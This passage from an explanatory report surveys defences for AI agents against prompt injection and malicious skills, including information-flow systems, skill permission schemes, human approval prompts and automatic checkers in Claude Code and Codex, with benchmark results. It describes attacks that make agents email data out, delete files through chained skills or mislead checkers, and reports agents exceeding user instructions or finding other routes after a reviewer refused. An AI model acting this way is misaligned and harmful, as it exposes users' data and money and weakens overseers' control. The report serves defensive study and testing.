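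CaMeL also reruns programs that fail. Whether a policy blocked a run can reveal one bit of a secret, and repeated runs can reveal the rest. Both leaks require a program with a particular structure. An attacker whose text never reaches the privileged model would find it hard to get such a program written, but one who controls a tool description or skill might manage it.

The team built its own system and checked the system's security theorems by computer in the proof language Lean. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, an agent using this system resisted all but 2 of 1,296 attacks and completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did when run without policies. The proofs cover how labels move through the software, but not whether an operator has labelled the right data as trusted.

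Connecting several protected agents creates another gap. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each running CaMeL without policies. A coordinating agent asked a database agent for information about job applicants, summarised it and asked a notification agent to send the summary to a colleague on Slack. The database contained an instruction to email the information to an outside address.

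The database agent and the coordinator treated this text as untrusted data, and their programs didn't change. But the coordinator put the summary into its request to the notification agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. The notification agent's privileged model read the planted instruction and added a step that emailed the data out.

The office could have the same problem if one agent read support tickets and another made payments. The researchers solve this by sending instructions and untrusted data through separate channels, so that the second agent's privileged model never reads the data. In a benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no protection, 0.2% when each agent was protected separately, and 0.0% with separate channels. Because the gap between 0.2% and 0.0% is small, the demonstration is stronger evidence than the benchmark that the channels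 matter. Separating the channels also reduced task completion, but by less for more capable models.

### Tasks that the agent can't plan in advance

Some tasks require the agent to follow instructions in the text it reads. If the manager asks it to deal with whatever is on a to-do list, no model can write the complete plan before reading the list. An invoice might also tell customers to register on a new payment site before paying, and that instruction could be legitimate.

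*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested defences on 60 tasks of this kind, covering shopping, GitHub and daily life. Every task required the agent to change its plan and included at least one helpful instruction from a third party. The table gives results for two of the models and includes a defence called DRIFT, which starts with a plan but can approve departures from it.

| Defence | GPT-4o: tasks completed | GPT-4o: attacks succeeded | Gemini 2.5 Pro: tasks completed | Gemini 2.5 Pro: attacks succeeded |
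|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% | 51.7% | 20.6% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 1.7% | 25.0% | 1.6% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 0.8% | 36.7% | 1.1% |

No attacks succeeded against CaMeL here, but that means little because it also completed no tasks. Progent had trouble choosing the right permissions among a larger set of tools, and its mistakes accumulated until it blocked almost everything the agent needed. A Llama model trained with a version of SecAlign completed 55.0% of the tasks, but 9.0% of attacks succeeded against it.

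These results are a worst case for defences that plan ahead, because the researchers chose tasks that such defences handle badly. They also told the agents never to ask the user for confirmation. An office that let agents ask would probably get more work done, but with more interruptions.

It is unclear how many ordinary tasks are like this. *AgentDyn* counts only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks as requiring the agent to change its plan. Costa and colleagues classified about 20 of the same tasks as dependent on data the agent has to read, including 43.8% of those in banking. Many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and do what it says, which is close to asking an agent to pay an invoice.

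Better models should complete some of the tasks that fail under FIDES. With GPT-4o, tasks sometimes failed because the model confused variable names or made unnecessary calls, and o1 used the variables better. But FIDES blocked other banking tasks because its policies forbid payments based on untrusted files. A more capable model can't complete those tasks unless someone relaxes the policy or approves the payment.

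Some newer designs try to be more flexible. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) lets a reading model use its tools until it reads untrusted data, such as an invoice or a ticket, and then blocks access to the sensitive ones. The model can therefore do trusted work that Willison's quarantined model can't.

### Permissions for skills

Skills are harder to handle because the agent builds its plan partly from them. For this reason, *Skill-Inject* (2026) argues that strictly separating instructions from data fails for skills. If the privileged model reads the office's PDF skill, the program it writes may include the skill's malicious steps along with the useful ones. If only the quarantined model reads the skill, none of its steps can direct tool use.

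A host could instead let the skill influence the plan but limit what the agent may do on the skill's behalf. The current skill format doesn't provide such a limit. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) explains that its optional allowed-tools field lists tools the agent may use without asking. In at least one major agent, every other tool remains available too, so the field can remove an approval step without restricting which tools the agent can use.

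Li and colleagues compare skills with ChatGPT Plugins, an earlier system that OpenAI shut down in April 2024. Each plugin had to declare its operations in a typed list, and the model could use only those. A skill doesn't have to declare what it needs, so even when a host runs it in a sandbox, it is hard to tell whether the sandbox is restrictive enough.

*Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) proposes confining each skill to the resources its author has declared. As in Hardy's remedy for the confused deputy, a skill would need specific permission to use a file, even if the agent could already reach it.

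*SkillGuard* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) builds and tests a similar system. Each skill comes with a list of permissions, such as reading files or contacting outside services. The software checks every action against the list, the host's default rules and the user's approvals, and denies anything that none of them allows. When a command runs a script, a small agent first works out which permissions the script needs.

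On the *Skill-Inject* benchmark, SkillGuard reduced the success rate of contextual injections from 35.3% to 20.7%, and of obvious ones from 36.7% to 18.0%. Task completion stayed the same in Gemini CLI and Claude Code and fell slightly in Codex. The agents used 24.7% more tokens on average. Some runs took longer, while others ended sooner because SkillGuard stopped the attack early.

About a fifth of the attacks still worked, probably in part because the permissions are broad. A skill that sends files to one service has permission to contact outside services, and a malicious line can use that permission to send files elsewhere. Pan and colleagues recommend listing the specific destinations allowed for the riskiest permissions. A malicious author can also request whatever permissions the attack requires, and a user might accept network access for a skill that promises backups.

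Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SkillScope*, argue that permissions should depend on the user's current request as well as the skill. They found a skill called deep-work that records periods of concentrated work and draws a chart of them. Its instructions also tell the agent to send the report to someone on Telegram and to collect the computer's network settings and command history. Neither action is necessary when a user asks to see the chart for the past week.

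SkillScope looks for excessive actions in a skill by generating requests that the skill could serve, then running the skill with a suspicious action removed. An action is excessive if the task still succeeds without it or if the request didn't authorise it. SkillScope found excessive actions in 6,590 of 68,312 public skills (9.6%), including some that developers probably added through carelessness. It can also rewrite a skill so that these actions run only when a request calls for them. In tests, this reduced the number of excessive actions by 88.6% without preventing any legitimate task.

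This method would probably remove the instruction to send finished forms to an archive server, because the agent can fill in a form without it. But it would also remove the instruction if the company wanted an archive and the manager hadn't mentioned it. To tell these cases apart, the system would need the company's policy as well as the manager's request.

A host can also use another model to control access to the skill's files. *Defenses & Enablers For Skill Injection Attacks on Terminal Based Agents* (Fujinuma, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) tests a "guardian" that either rewrites the files in advance or mediates whenever the agent opens one. Rewording the attacks raised their success rate to as much as 81.4% without a guardian, and the mediating version reduced it to 18.6%. This protection is not guaranteed, because it depends on the guardian detecting the attack.

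Permissions for individual skills can also miss harm caused by several skills together. *Chaining Skills to Hijack LLM Agents* (2026) describes a user who asks an agent to summarise some files and keep the originals. A malicious skill gets the agent to record that the summary is finished and that one of the originals is approved for clean-up. A separate clean-up skill that relies on this record could then delete that original without exceeding its own permissions. Chains of malicious skills caused the intended harm in 512 of 690 attempts (74.2%). If genuine and false approvals look the same in the record, a rule that checks only the record will either let some attacks through or block some legitimate work.

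## Human approval and automatic permission checks

Several defences, including Progent, A-VIP and Meta's Agents Rule of Two, sometimes fall back on human approval. They then depend on the person to notice a bad request and refuse it.

The approval step comes between the model's output and the tool. Suppose the bookkeeping agent writes a call to pay $1,240 to an account. Because the call uses the payment tool, the host holds it and shows the manager a description. The host makes the call if the manager approves it, and otherwise returns the refusal to the model, which can try something else. The model can't skip this step unless it has another route to the payment service, such as a command line and a credential it can read.

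### What MCP requires and what hosts do

The Model Context Protocol specification states as a principle that hosts "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool". This "must" is in lower case, and under the specification's conventions the word is binding only in capitals. The specification also states that the protocol can't enforce the principle.

The Model Context Protocol's detailed rules on tools are mostly recommendations. It advises that a person should always be able to refuse a call, and that clients should ask for confirmation of sensitive operations and show the user a tool's inputs before sending them. It requires clients to distrust labels describing a tool's behaviour unless they come from a trusted server. A host therefore shouldn't skip confirmation for a currency converter on an untrusted server just because the server's operator has labelled it harmless.

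Hosts have chosen quite different defaults.

| Host | Calls that run without review | What happens to other calls |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Reading files, editing files in the project | An automatic checker allows or blocks them |
| Codex | Reading files, editing permitted folders, running commands in a sandbox | The user decides, unless automatic review is on |
| ChatGPT in chat mode | Actions that need no permission | The user approves each one |

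Claude Code's older Manual mode stops before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans. It is the default on every plan from version 2.1.283, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). A downloaded project can't turn off the permission checks through its own settings file.

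The name of a permission setting can be misleading. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents in May and June. The Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking even when set to "Needs approval", and the researchers found no way to prevent this short of removing the tool. ChatGPT's agent mode, which controls a remote browser, had no permission settings for that browser and opened Gmail without asking, although chat mode asked first.

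### What makes a prompt useful

The host has to build the approval prompt's description from the tool call itself, because if the model writes the description, an injection that changed the call can change the description too. The prompt also has to show the real recipient, amount and data in full. In Invariant Labs' test, Cursor's approval dialog came from the host but cut off the argument that contained the SSH key.

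An approval prompt, even an accurate one, is little use if the user can't judge the request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without prompts, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (a few reports involved both). For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. Most approval prompts in current products show only a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026).

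A payment is easier to read than a command, but the manager still can't tell from an account number whether it belongs to the printing firm. The host could compare the number with the supplier records and display the result.

The approval should also cover only the call shown on the screen, so that a changed amount or recipient requires a new approval. Breckenridge and colleagues' tests of spending caps showed that approval has to come through something the agent can't operate.

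### How people respond to prompts

Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, by Anthropic's count in March 2026. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands were probably safe, so these rates alone don't prove carelessness. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. People may examine a plan more closely because they can understand it, although they may also reject one because they want the work done differently.

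Anthropic also ran a controlled test of users' attention to permission prompts. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Even fresh testers let through more than four in five dangerous commands, so fatigue explains only part of the problem. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so people protecting their own files may do better. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to replace these prompts with its own checker.

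People outside software did better in a different kind of test, though not well. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 of them supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. The prompts described each action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount. When participants had to decide on every action, they approved 40.3% of the excessive ones. In that condition, 88% allowed an unrequested call to the airport, 35% let the assistant read private messages and 32% let it buy a $25 lounge pass.

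Some of these approvals may have been sensible, because a traveller might welcome the call to the airport. The study also didn't involve an attacker. But it shows that a clear description doesn't guarantee a refusal, particularly when the action looks helpful, as many injected actions do.

Developers who are experienced or cautious in other work still seem to approve agent actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action this way. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, not significantly lower than among the rest. For reading secrets or other sensitive files, 21% often approved without close review, and for using the internet or connected tools, 36% did.

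Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve without close review than those who didn't (70% vs. 43%). The gap remained after accounting for how often and how long people had used agents. This gives little support to the idea that warning users will make them check, though it doesn't show that knowledge makes people careless.

### Standing permissions

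People who tire of approval prompts often set the host to skip them. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that allowed some shell commands in advance, according to Anthropic. Many of these rules allowed any command that starts a Python or JavaScript program, which is almost the same as allowing everything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off entirely.

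A user who sets such a rule has a familiar, harmless command in mind, but the host applies the rule to every command that matches. In Schmotz and colleagues' demonstration, the earlier approval therefore also covered the malicious backup script. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report that a sizable minority of OpenAI's staff allowed every command beginning with "python", and that one person's settings always allowed Codex to start another copy of itself with no restrictions.

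Standing permissions can also outlast the task. Michael and Roesner found that the Claude Cowork app gave users no way to revoke its access to a folder. New sessions started without access, but reopening an old session restored it.

Narrow approval rules are much safer than broad ones. A rule that lets the bookkeeping agent pay the printing firm's recorded account up to $200 a month gives an attacker little to exploit, but a rule that always allows the payment tool removes the check altogether. Rules that always deny an action don't carry this risk. Anthropic says that in Claude Code these rules apply in every mode, even when the other checks are off.

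Most people may not want to make these decisions in advance. One group in Yan's study set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but the group blocked only about 40% of the excessive actions, compared with 59.6% for the group that decided on everything. The size of the gap is uncertain because the groups were small and Yan recruited some of the rule-setting group later, but fewer prompts didn't make these participants more careful.

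### Automatic checkers

An automatic checker is a second model that reviews calls in the user's place. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how it works:

1. The host allows calls that can't change anything, such as reading a file, and edits within the project. It also applies the user's narrow standing permissions but ignores the broad ones.
2. A fast check examines every other call and gives a yes-or-no verdict, leaning towards blocking.
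3. If the fast check objects, the same model examines the call again, this time reasoning step by step.
4. If the second check also objects, the host returns the refusal to the agent, which looks for a safer way to do the task. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the host turns to the user.

The second check exists mainly to reduce false alarms. On 10,000 real calls by Anthropic employees, it cut them from 8.5% to 0.4%. But on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions, the share of dangerous actions that got through rose from 6.6% to 17%.

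Codex has a similar option. The agent works in a sandbox, and a separate reviewer decides on requests to act outside it. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, and the reviewer examined the other 720. It refused seven, and the agent found another way in four of those cases, so only three reached a person.

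The table gives published miss rates for both checkers.

| Checker | Test | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, March 2026 | 52 real actions beyond the user's instructions | 17% |
| Claude Code, March 2026 | 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 5.7% |
| Claude Code, August 2026 | The dangerous commands shown to the 1,053 testers | 11% |
| Claude Code, August 2026 | Attacks by Apollo Research, after Anthropic strengthened the checker | 7% |
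| Codex, April 2026 | Synthetic actions beyond the user's instructions | 9.7% |
| Codex, April 2026 | Synthetic injections to run code, steal secrets or upload data | 0.7% |

The tests differ too much to rank the two products. The 17% figure comes from so few cases that the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. Codex's miss rate rises from 0.7% to 9.8% when the test includes deletions and tampering with data, although OpenAI considers many of those misses too minor to block. Codex's reviewer refused 0.9% of the real requests that users had approved. Some of those refusals may have been right, because people approve requests so readily.

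Both developers tested their own products, but the direct comparison with human testers is hard to dismiss. Claude Code's checker blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked only six that the checker had allowed. The checker's success rate didn't decline during a long session.

### What the checkers read

A checker is a language model, so hostile text could mislead it as well. To limit this, Anthropic gives the checker only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes tool outputs, where most injections arrive, and the agent's explanations, which might persuade the checker to allow a bad call. Anthropic's probes scan the tool outputs separately and warn the agent about anything suspicious.

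An instruction in a support ticket therefore can't reach the checker directly. It can still influence the agent, which writes the calls that the checker reads. The checker would probably reject a refund that the manager never requested. But if the manager asks the agent to pay the printing firm's invoice and an impostor's email supplies the account number, the checker sees a request to pay and a matching payment. It can't tell where the account number came from. Anthropic accepts this loss of information to keep injections out of the checker's input.

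Checkers can also misjudge consent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A request to "clean up" some work, for example, doesn't authorise deleting its history. If the manager told the bookkeeping agent to sort out the overdue invoices, a checker could wrongly take that as permission to pay them all.

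According to OpenAI, Codex's reviewer receives the planned action and recent context. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that testers misled the reviewer into approving commands, and don't expect this kind of system ever to give firm guarantees.

Checkers that classify tools in advance depend on text the server provides. Yan built one that reads each tool's name, description and arguments and assigns it to categories such as spending or deleting. When a rule banned a category, the checker still allowed 14% of the tools that belonged in it. Yan tested only tools with honest descriptions.

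The best evidence on injections comes from an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, with 72 scenarios and ten attempts at each. None of the attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But the average attack success rate against those models was only 0.09% without the checker, so the test shows little about what the checker added. A checker's effect is clearer in the Codex results, where attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with automatic review. The attacks were fixed in advance and developed against an older Claude model, so an attacker who adapted to either checker might do better.

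A checker that refers suspicious calls to the user still depends on the user to decide correctly. In another of Yan's groups, a model handled eight actions itself and referred ten to participants, including all seven excessive ones. Participants approved the excessive actions 46.1% of the time.

### Three approval rules over a day of 200 calls

The number of approval prompts depends mostly on the rule for when to ask. Suppose the bookkeeping agent makes 200 calls in a working day, in 20 sessions of ten calls each. Assume 7.2% of the calls are sensitive, which is the share of actions that left the sandbox in OpenAI's example. In half the sessions, the agent reads a stranger's email or ticket on its fourth call, and six more calls follow.

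| Rule | Calculation | Prompts per day | Time to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about every call | 20 × 10 | 200 | 26 minutes |
| Ask about sensitive calls | 200 × 7.2% | About 14 | 2 minutes |
| Ask about every call after untrusted text enters the session | 10 × 6 | 60 | 8 minutes |

The times use the average of 7.9 seconds per decision in Yan's study and leave out the cost of being interrupted.

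Asking every time covers every call but wears out the person answering. Suppose the manager refuses dangerous calls as often as Anthropic's testers did: 17% of the time for the first 50 prompts of the day and 5% after that. If the attack is equally likely to appear at any prompt, the chance of a refusal is:

(50 × 17% + 150 × 5%) / 200 = 8%

On the same assumptions, the chance of stopping an attack is 17% with 14 prompts and 15% with 60. Cutting the number of prompts roughly doubles the chance but leaves it low. The office would gain more from prompts that the manager can judge, such as a warning that an account isn't in the supplier records.

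Asking for approval only on sensitive calls works only if the list of sensitive calls is correct. A web request may look harmless and still carry a password in its address. The 7.2% figure also comes from coding, and a larger share of calls would be sensitive for an agent that mainly pays invoices. At 20%, the manager would get 40 prompts.

Under the rule based on untrusted text, the number of prompts depends heavily on how the manager organises the work. If the agent handled the whole day in one session and read a ticket on its fourth call, the manager would get 196 prompts. The host also has to decide whether skills and tool descriptions count as untrusted. If they do, almost every session contains untrusted text from the start, and the rule amounts to asking every time. If they don't, a malicious skill can trigger a payment without an approval prompt.

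If the last two rules were combined, the host would require approval only for sensitive calls made after untrusted text has entered the session. This combined rule is close to the Agents Rule of Two. It would produce about four prompts a day, or seven if the sensitive calls all came late in their sessions, which is few enough that the manager could check each payment against the original invoice. It would still miss a payment triggered by a skill that the host treats as trusted, so the office would also need a spending limit and a list of approved payees.

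An automatic checker can cover the calls that no one reviews. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users can require a person's approval for chosen actions even in auto mode. The company still recommends reviewing high-stakes changes to live systems by hand. The office could likewise let the checker handle routine calls and have the manager use a separate phone to approve any payment to a new account.
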